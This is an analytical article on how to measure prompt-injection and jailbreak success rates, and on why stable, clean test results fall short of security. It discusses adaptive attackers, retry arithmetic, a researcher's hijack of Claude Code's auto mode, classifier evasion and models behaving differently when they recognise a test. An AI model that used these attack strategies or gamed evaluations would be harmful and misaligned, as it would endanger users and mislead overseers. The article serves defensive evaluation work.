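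The number of trials needed also depends on the gap between the acceptable and elevated rates. If the elevated rate is 1%, halving the odds takes 138 trials when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, but only 77 when it is a tenth. The rate in the ladder is better treated as the rate that the tester has decided would be unacceptable. Kaur sometimes describes it as the true rate of a harm category, which would make the ladder hard to use because nobody knows that rate before the test.

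One of the preprint's prominent claims, that clean results can outweigh observed harms, needs a similar correction. Kaur writes that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harm. But about five harms would be expected at that elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so a single harm is also evidence for the lower rate, and Kaur is comparing two reassuring results. A clean result outweighs a harm that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, as Kaur's own formulas imply. One confirmed success still shows that an attack can work, and no number of failed attempts can rule that out.

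A few trials can also be informative if the test separates safe from unsafe systems well. Kaur's example is an expert attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last response. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe.

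Kaur's best illustration of why the unit of counting matters is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. As Kaur reports it, Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each at temperature 1, and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, though, and Anthropic doesn't report in the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever any of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful, which suggests that harmful responses clustered by prompt.

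Kaur, the preprint's only author, works for the security company APIsec. The mathematics is easy to check, and Kaur presents it as an application of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 result on zero counts. The conclusions depend more on the assumptions than on the mathematics. The formulas hold only if trials are approximately independent, the scoring rule stays fixed, and the same harm rate applies to every trial. Repeated runs of a small suite violate the independence assumption, so more trials are required. Kaur also assumes the harm rates, because developers have published few real ones. The formulas cover only inputs like those in the test, a limit that Kaur discusses separately.

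### Are three runs enough?

Several studies recommend far fewer runs than these calculations require. Larsen advises at least three runs per request. In a simulation using the 20 responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each request, a single response matched the majority label for 92.5% of requests, and reaching 95% took three responses.

But an attacker needs only one success, so matching the majority label is too weak a standard for an attack test. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, all three runs in a three-run test will fail 51% of the time.

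In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (April 2026), Luo and Gowda come closer to the attacker's point of view and measure the any-of-k rate. They sampled one to five responses to each harmful request from JailbreakBench, using several small models, including distilgpt2, two Qwen 2.5 models and a Gemma model. Sampling more responses revealed more successes for every model, with the largest gains between one response and about three. Luo and Gowda conclude that three responses capture most of the vulnerability observable in practice.

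The first finding follows from the choice of measure, since adding responses can never lower an any-of-k rate. The conclusion about three responses is weaker, because the gains would shrink even if most of the vulnerability remained hidden. For attacks that each succeed 10% of the time, the first five runs add 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6 percentage points. About 27% of these attacks succeed at least once in three runs and 41% in five, so three runs reveal about two thirds of what five reveal. But all of these attacks can succeed, and 59% of them would still have no successes after five runs. In the jailbreak tests by Feng and colleagues, attacks were still succeeding on new requests after 100 tries.

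The study used simple rules to judge responses, checking for refusals and instruction-like text, so some of the additional successes may be false positives. Successes were also scarce. With three responses per prompt, the Gemma model produced only four, so one or two more or fewer would noticeably change its curve.

The scarcity also affected the second part of the study, which tested whether software could recognise a successful jailbreak from the response alone. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.180 for distilgpt2 on a measure that combines how many successes it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. It scored 0.051 for Gemma, for which random guessing would score about 0.02. Luo and Gowda point out that safer models are harder to evaluate because their few remaining failures leave both the tester and the classifier with few examples.

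A few runs per case can still make sense for screening a large suite, as long as the tester doesn't describe individual cases as safe. In the phase where Broadwater collected only three responses per prompt, several of the models had no failures on most prompts. For any one of those prompts, three clean responses exclude only failure rates above 63%.

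## Why is a stable result not proof of security?

Suppose the email assistant ignores the hidden instruction in all ten runs, or forwards the message in all ten. Both results are perfectly stable because stability only requires the verdicts to agree, but security depends on whether an attacker can get what they want. Stability and resistance can therefore combine in four ways.

| | Resistant to this email | Vulnerable to this email |
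|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The assistant ignores the instruction in all ten runs | The assistant forwards the message in all ten runs |
| **Unstable** | The assistant tries to forward the message in three runs, but the mail server blocks unknown addresses | The assistant forwards the message in three runs |

Whether the result is unstable but resistant depends on what the judge counts. If the judge counts only messages that reach the tester's inbox, all ten runs are failures and the result is stable. The result is unstable if the judge counts every attempt to send mail.

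Operators hope the assistant will resist the attack in every run, but that result applies only to the email tested. The same assistant might forward the message every time in response to a different email.

### Stability without security

An operator can make a system perfectly stable without making it harder to attack. The simplest way is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Suppose the first token decides whether the assistant obeys, and at temperature 1, one email has a 10% chance of producing a compliant first token and another has a 60% chance.

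| | Sampling at temperature 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of email A | 10% | 0% |
| Success rate of email B | 60% | 100% |
| Average success rate | 35% | 50% |
| Average pairwise agreement | 0.67 | 1.0 |

As in Miller's example, greedy decoding moves each success rate to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. If email B had started at 40%, both rates would have fallen to zero, so the effect on the average depends on the emails. Agreement between runs rises to 1 in both cases, apart from the effect of small numerical differences.

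Greedy decoding stops an attacker from getting lucky by resending email A. But the attacker can reword the email, and a wording that works once will work nearly every time. This helps an attacker who can practise on another copy of the product but has only one chance against the real target.

Storing responses has a similar effect. If a server saved its first response to each input and returned that copy from then on, every case would have an agreement of 1, including cases where the saved response was harmful.

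### How far retries get an attacker

An attacker can repeat the same attack against an unstable system. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. The attacker needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) tries, rounded up, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per try | Average tries to first success | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
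|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 2 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 50 | 35 | 149 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 347 | 1,497 |

If each email independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who sends 149 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and software can send that many in seconds. An attacker with many targets doesn't need to retry. If one email has a 0.2% chance of working on each assistant that reads it, sending it to 10,000 assistants will produce about 20 successes.

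Anthropic reports success rates by number of attempts in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Several of these figures come from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for an older model, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier 2026) quotes those for two newer ones. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card and cover attacks on a model that operates a graphical interface. The last column gives the any-of-k formula's prediction if every scenario had the average single-attempt rate.

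| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. But within each row, the success rate rises several-fold with more attempts. It stays below the prediction, as expected when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

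Safeguards outside the model helped but didn't change the overall pattern. With them, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

The Gray Swan results also differ widely between developers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic published these comparisons with its competitors, which is a reason for someone else to repeat them.

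### The average input and the best input

Retries assume that the attacker keeps using the same attack. A capable attacker will look for a better one. If p(x) is the success rate of input x, a repeated test of N cases estimates the average of their success rates:

[p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_N)]/N

The attacker wants the input with the highest p(x) among all the inputs they can send. More runs make the average more precise but no closer to that maximum.

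Suppose there are 1,000 possible emails, of which 999 never work and one works 90% of the time. The average success rate is 0.09%. A tester who picks 72 of them at random has a 7.2% chance of including the one that works. If the tester misses it, every run will fail, whether the tester runs each email ten times or ten thousand times. An attacker who sends each of the 1,000 emails once has a 90% chance of finding it. After that, the attacker needs about 1.1 tries per success, whereas the average rate implies more than 1,100.

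Cryptographers define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power. Tests of language models can't offer that guarantee, because nobody can list all the possible inputs or prove that none of them works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it secure. A failed attack is therefore informative only if the tester made a serious attempt.

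### When the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed sets of known attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, which change each attempt based on earlier responses, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

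Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them, but an adaptive search raised the rates above 95% for both. Against a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Repeating only the fixed attacks would have produced low and probably stable success rates against all three.

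An attacker doesn't always need to know how the defence works. One defence runs the model a second time to check for hidden instructions. An automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. Because this compares a group with a program, it doesn't show that any one person would have beaten the search.

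Some of the rise from near zero to above 90% may come from the many attempts an adaptive search makes, rather than from adaptation itself. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that screen for malicious text, they also let the attacker see the filter's confidence score, which a real product might not reveal. The defences were mostly research prototypes, tested on models that are now old. Still, the study is strong evidence that fixed attacks can have a low success rate even when a defence provides almost no protection.

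*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes earlier experiments that measured new attacks and repeated attempts separately. The agent tested was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the agent's tasks, and tested them on other tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest known attack. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces that they weren't designed for.

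To test repetition, CAISI tried each attack on five harmful goals 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some must have had a much lower rate. Either adaptation or repetition can change the result a great deal, but the two increases started from different baselines and covered different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much more adaptation contributes.

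The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, then demanding a ransom. An average across these goals treats every success as equally serious. A security team would probably worry more about a rare success at the ransom goal than frequent success at sending a harmless email.

Later tests have also found weaknesses in newer models. In a public competition organised by Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so they weren't all equally easy to attack.

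Developers have also begun to report results against adaptive attackers. According to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 model card, an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The single-attempt rate without safeguards is higher than the model's 5.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts. The environments differ, but the comparison shows why the number of attempts is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

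Newer models do better in some respects. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it covers. The smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of the Haiku tests left out the safeguards Anthropic adds in production.

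### The 72-scenario evaluation

A test of coding agents published in August 2026 shows how results can be perfectly stable and still miss a successful attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other software looks for hidden instructions in the web pages and files the agent reads.

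Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs before making auto mode the default for most subscribers. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action outside the test, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. The company also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used its own software to connect both products to a browser.

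| Agent and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, without the automated check | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access and no review | 19.03% |

Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with the automated review in Codex and in 137 of 720 (19.03%) without it. The review therefore seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of the review shortly before the announcement, which could change the result.

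It is much less clear how much Anthropic's own check contributes, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160. Even if the check had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it. The result is good evidence that these models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence about how much auto mode adds.

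In the trials with auto mode, every attack scenario failed in all ten runs, so the results were perfectly stable. The upper bound of 0.42% to 4.1% calculated earlier for such a result applies to other attacks only if the tested scenarios are a random sample of them, and a real attacker does not choose attacks at random.

Trajectory Labs also used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so that all the tested models would face them for the first time. This made the comparison more even, but nobody adapted the attacks to the current models or to auto mode. In the Gray Swan competition, CAISI found that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, these attacks may be an easy test for them.

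In a different test from the same announcement, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did look for weaknesses in the check itself. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both groups, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, it now caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. The results show that the classifier could fail against attacks designed to defeat it, but the 7% is not an estimate of how often it would miss attacks in ordinary use.

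In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that the check was better than asking people to approve every action. In another experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. But Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

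In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had tested Opus 5 in auto mode with an attack outside the 72 scenarios. He ran three variants five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. He described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but they show that the attack could work repeatedly.

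The two results don't contradict each other. If the test had included a 73rd scenario with a 70% success rate, an operator would have seen the average for the whole suite rise from zero to only about 1%. An attacker who knew that scenario would still have succeeded more often than not.

In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed and that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". In its August announcement, Anthropic had written that auto mode reduces risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk", because it relies on classification systems. The company still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

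### What a low, stable success rate is worth

A defender could reply that no security measure stops every attacker, and that a low success rate still makes attacks more expensive. This is a good argument when failed attempts have a cost. Suppose the operator notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. On each try, the attack succeeds with probability p, or it fails and the operator notices with probability (1 − p) × d. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

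p/[p + (1 − p) × d]

| Success rate per try | Operator notices 10% of failures | Operator notices 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 33% |
| 2% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |

If the operator never notices failed attempts, a patient attacker eventually succeeds at any of these rates. With even modest monitoring, cutting the per-attempt success rate from 20% to 0.2% reduces the attacker's overall chance of success from 71% to 2%. A low rate therefore gives much more protection with monitoring than without it.

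Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider the resources an attacker needs, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken. They don't accept a few days of computing time as a real barrier, but they do consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Their results are compatible with the defender's argument, because a defence can stop most casual attackers and still fail against a determined one.

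Fixed tests are also useful for catching regressions, meaning faults that an update introduces or brings back. If an attack that used to fail every time now succeeds 30% of the time, ten runs have a 97% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 30% for a single run. Keeping the attacks the same helps here because the operator wants to know whether old weaknesses have returned.

Failed attempts hinder attackers least when they can practise out of the victim's sight. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial coding agent and try attacks on their own computer. The agent's developer might notice these attempts on its servers, but the eventual victim can't. If the attack then works 70% of the time, the first attempt against the victim will probably succeed, with no earlier failures for the victim to notice.

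## What do the results say about attacks that were not tested?

Rehberger's attack succeeded in most of his runs even though all 72 of Trajectory Labs' scenarios had failed against Claude Code in auto mode. Results from tested attacks support a claim about untested ones only if the tester defined the population of attacks the claim covers, which few testers do, and drew enough cases from it independently and by a known random method.

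### What a random sample allows

Suppose the operator of the email assistant kept all 40,000 emails that its filter flagged as attacks last year. This archive is a sampling frame, a list of every member of the population. The tester picks 200 emails at random, runs each one once and sees no successes. By the zero-success formula, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate is 1.5%. Because every email in the archive had the same chance of selection, the bound applies to the average over all 40,000, including the 39,800 that the tester never ran.

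The tester also has to pick the emails independently. Because of the design effect, 20 emails from each of ten senders would count as fewer than 200 independent emails. Even then, the bound doesn't cover attacks that the filter missed or attacks invented later, because neither kind is in the archive.

### How testers choose their cases

Testers rarely have an archive like this. They usually write cases by hand, collect published ones or generate variations of a few templates. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the repetition in AdvBench, which supplied more than half of Larsen's prompts. Over 45% of its requests were nearly identical to at least one other (a similarity of 0.95 or more). At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with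 16% duplicates at the 0.85 threshold.

The choice of prompts can also raise or lower a success rate. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of commercial models, used prompts that the team had chosen partly for their high success rates. Conley and Chang warn that the results describe this curated set and don't estimate how common such failures are in the real world. The 2,100-question suite that Kaur examined has the opposite problem. Its builders removed questions with highly sensitive keywords so that commercial services would accept the rest, and a clean result doesn't apply to the removed questions.

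The population behind suites like these is therefore undefined, and the margin of error on their average applies to no wider group of attacks.

### The linking assumption

Kaur argues that a clean result on one distribution of inputs does not limit the success rate on another. Let h(x) be the probability that input x succeeds, Q(x) the share of test inputs that are x, and P(x) the share of attackers' inputs that are x. A test estimates the average of h(x) weighted by Q(x). The operator wants to know the average weighted by P(x), which can be very different.

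Suppose the email assistant obeys every instruction hidden in an attached calendar invitation and ignores all others. The test program attaches an invitation to one email in 10,000, but attackers have discovered the weakness and attach one to 95% of their emails. A test of 1,000 emails has about a 90% chance of including no invitations. If it includes none, it will give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. That bound is correct for the test program's mix of emails, where the true rate is 0.01%, but attackers will succeed 95% of the time.

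To get from the test's average success rate to the attackers', the tester needs a linking assumption, a claim about how the two sets of inputs are related. For example, the tester might assume that no input is more than ten times as common among attacks as in the test. The attackers' average success rate then can't be more than ten times the test's, so an upper bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. In the calendar example, invitations are 9,500 times as common among attacks as in the test, so the bound would be above 100% and therefore useless. Attackers choose inputs because they work, so the tester usually has no good reason to assume that the ratio is small.

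This argument proves that the tester needs an assumption, but some such assumptions may be true. For example, if most attackers copy published attacks, a suite of published attacks may predict their success rate quite well.

Golchin and Wetter show that a tester can be very wrong to assume that models that refuse a request in one wording will also refuse it in others. They rewrote AdvBench's requests without the overtly alarming language while trying to keep the same aim and details, and the average success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the rewriting changed the context of some requests, and a language model judged whether the answers were still harmful and practical.

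### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

Kaur also measured how closely AdvBench and HarmBench resemble 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored pairs of texts by the words they share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 to 0.19 on average) as to the user queries (about 0.06).

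This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but they were never meant to. Cooking questions would probably also resemble each other more than they resembled general queries. Real attacks may be very similar to the benchmarks or very different from them, and Kaur's measurement can't show which, because it compares the benchmarks with ordinary conversations. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

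### Why more attacks do not mean more coverage

Automated tools can produce thousands of successful attacks, but a large number may not mean broad coverage. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection leads to a better defence. It used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever one hijacks the target agent. The researchers ran both tools against two small models on 560 pairs of user tasks and attack goals, and saved every injection that worked.

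They then retrained each target on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the target for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to copy what it had done when there was no attack. They attacked the retrained models on 40 new pairs with three methods that neither tool had used. The table gives the success rate of whichever method worked best.

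| Target and retraining method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith found more attacks against both models (7,132 against 4,282 for Qwen, and 1,783 against 1,671 for Llama), but its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. This is weak evidence of a harmful effect, because each task is worth 2.5 points and three of the four gaps amount to only one or two tasks. The largest gap, 19 tasks against 11, just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt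 injection*, the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen model. It is safer to conclude that finding 67% more attacks on Qwen brought no clear benefit.

He, Wang and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. Both tools have a feature meant to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in the text rather than in the technique. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could earn its variety reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

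To test this explanation, He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and used software to reduce the descriptions to recurring techniques. After every 25 training steps, they scored from 0 to 1 how fully the techniques found so far could explain attacks from a separate published method. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two checkpoints and sometimes fell. The researchers' own tool, which gets an extra reward for using a new technique, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

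The falling scores are a reason to be careful with this measure, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove techniques from it. The researchers suggest that repeated techniques may crowd out rarer ones when the software builds its set. The scores also depend on a language model's grading and on one comparison method. Even so, they give no sign that coverage kept growing with the number of attacks.

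### Estimating what a tool has yet to find

A tester can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how often a tool is likely to find new techniques. Suppose the tester labels a tool's 200 successful attacks by technique, and five techniques appear exactly once. The estimate is the number of techniques seen once divided by the number of successes, or 5/200, so about 2.5% of the tool's further successes would use a technique the tester hasn't seen.

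To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 200 successes at random and checking whether its technique appears among the other 199. The technique will be missing only if the removed success is one of the five whose technique appears once, which has a probability of 5/200. The 201st success relates to the first 200 in almost the same way, so the chance that it uses a new technique is about 5/200, or 2.5%. If 40 techniques had appeared once, the estimate would be 20%, and the tester would have a much better reason to keep the tool running.

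The estimate is rough for a collection this small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at slightly more than 0.6/n, where n is the number of successes. With 200 successes, that is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points. The error is usually smaller when few techniques appear only once. The estimate also doesn't show how many techniques remain, because 2.5% could be the combined share of one technique or of fifty.

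The mathematical guarantees for the estimate, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) summarises, require independent draws from one distribution. A tool that is still learning breaks this condition because its mix of techniques keeps changing. The tester should therefore stop the training and collect a new batch from the finished tool. The estimate also depends on how techniques are labelled. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the categories in some existing lists of prompt injection techniques overlap. Two testers using such a list could count different numbers of techniques that appear only once in the same 200 attacks.

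Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the tool that produced the attacks. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), which uses Good-Turing to decide which of several sources to search next, makes a separate estimate for each source. A human attacker may use a technique that the tool would never produce. The tester would get the same 2.5% whether or not that technique existed, so the estimate contains no information about this attacker.

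### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

Cisco's study shows how much results can depend on which attacks a tester samples. In May 2026, Conley and Chang reported two tests of the same 15 commercial models. The single-turn test sent each model 2,006 prompts and judged one response to each. The multi-turn test made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

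| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest success rate in the single-turn test and the lowest of all 15 models in the multi-turn test. A buyer who saw only one test's ranking would get a misleading idea of how the models ranked in the other.

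The Nova results can't mean that these models are more secure against an attacker who has more turns, because that attacker could always send the best single-turn prompt and stop. The two tests used different attacks, and the multi-turn attacks evidently failed to expose weaknesses that the single-turn prompts had exposed. The rises for other models may also come partly from the choice of attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations.

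The comparison is even harder because the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks. Conversations contained almost five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Attacks in the same conversation are probably similar, which would make the reported uncertainty too small. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have.

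Cisco, which sells security products, concluded from the study that companies need protection outside the model, including guardrails that filter inputs and outputs, according to SC Media. That conclusion suits its business, although Chang also says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails don't eliminate the risk. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, particularly because the study doesn't recheck the original verdicts.

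### When the model has seen the test cases

A model's developer may have trained it on some of the test cases, either deliberately or because published cases ended up in the training data. Suppose the model learned in training to refuse 80 of a suite's 100 attacks, and each of the other 20 succeeds 30% of the time. The suite's average success rate is 6%, but the rate for attacks the model hasn't seen is 30%, and repeated runs would not reveal the gap.

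Conley and Chang cite a survey of 210 AI safety benchmarks that lists this kind of contamination among the benchmarks' technical faults. Training can affect the score even if it doesn't include the test cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning in their reasoning that they were being tested.

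A tester can look for contamination by writing new cases of similar difficulty and comparing the success rates. A large gap suggests contamination, but it could also mean that the new cases are harder to resist.

### When the model recognises the test

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the request looks like a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found such statements in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026). If recognizing a test makes a model more cautious, attacks will succeed less often in the test than in real use. Repeated runs won't reveal this difference, because every run of a case contains the same clues, such as an obviously invented company name.

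Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rates on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open reasoning models' benchmark answers were little affected when the models said they were being tested.

Recognizing a test may also make a model more likely to comply. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) separated two kinds of statement in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities rather than its limits. A test that looks like a test of ability could therefore overstate how often an attack would succeed in real use. This result is a correlation, so it doesn't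 prove that the recognition caused the compliance.

To find the cause, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues identified the 5,000 neurons, the small computing units of the network, whose activity differed most when the reasoning mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their usual average reduced such mentions to at most 1.4% of runs, and in the model QwQ-32B it also reduced refusals. The loss of the mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. The drop is therefore weak evidence that QwQ had refused because it detected the test.

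A tester therefore can't estimate real-world behaviour just by suppressing a model's remarks about being tested. Discarding the runs that contain them isn't enough either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. These experiments also used harmful requests and open models, so they provide little direct evidence about prompt injection or the leading commercial systems.

### What held-out attack families add

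An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same technique. A team can hold out whole families while it builds a defence, then test the defence on them. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between the attack success rates for known and held-out families, because a model may have learned to refuse particular wordings without becoming better at avoiding the harm.

Suppose a team collects ten families of 20 attacks each and uses eight of the families to build its defence. Attacks from those eight families succeed 1% of the time, and attacks from the other two succeed 20% of the time. The gap suggests that the defence depends on features of the familiar attacks. If the team had split the 200 attacks at random into one group for building the defence and another for testing it, nearly every family would have had attacks in both groups, and the gap would probably not have appeared.

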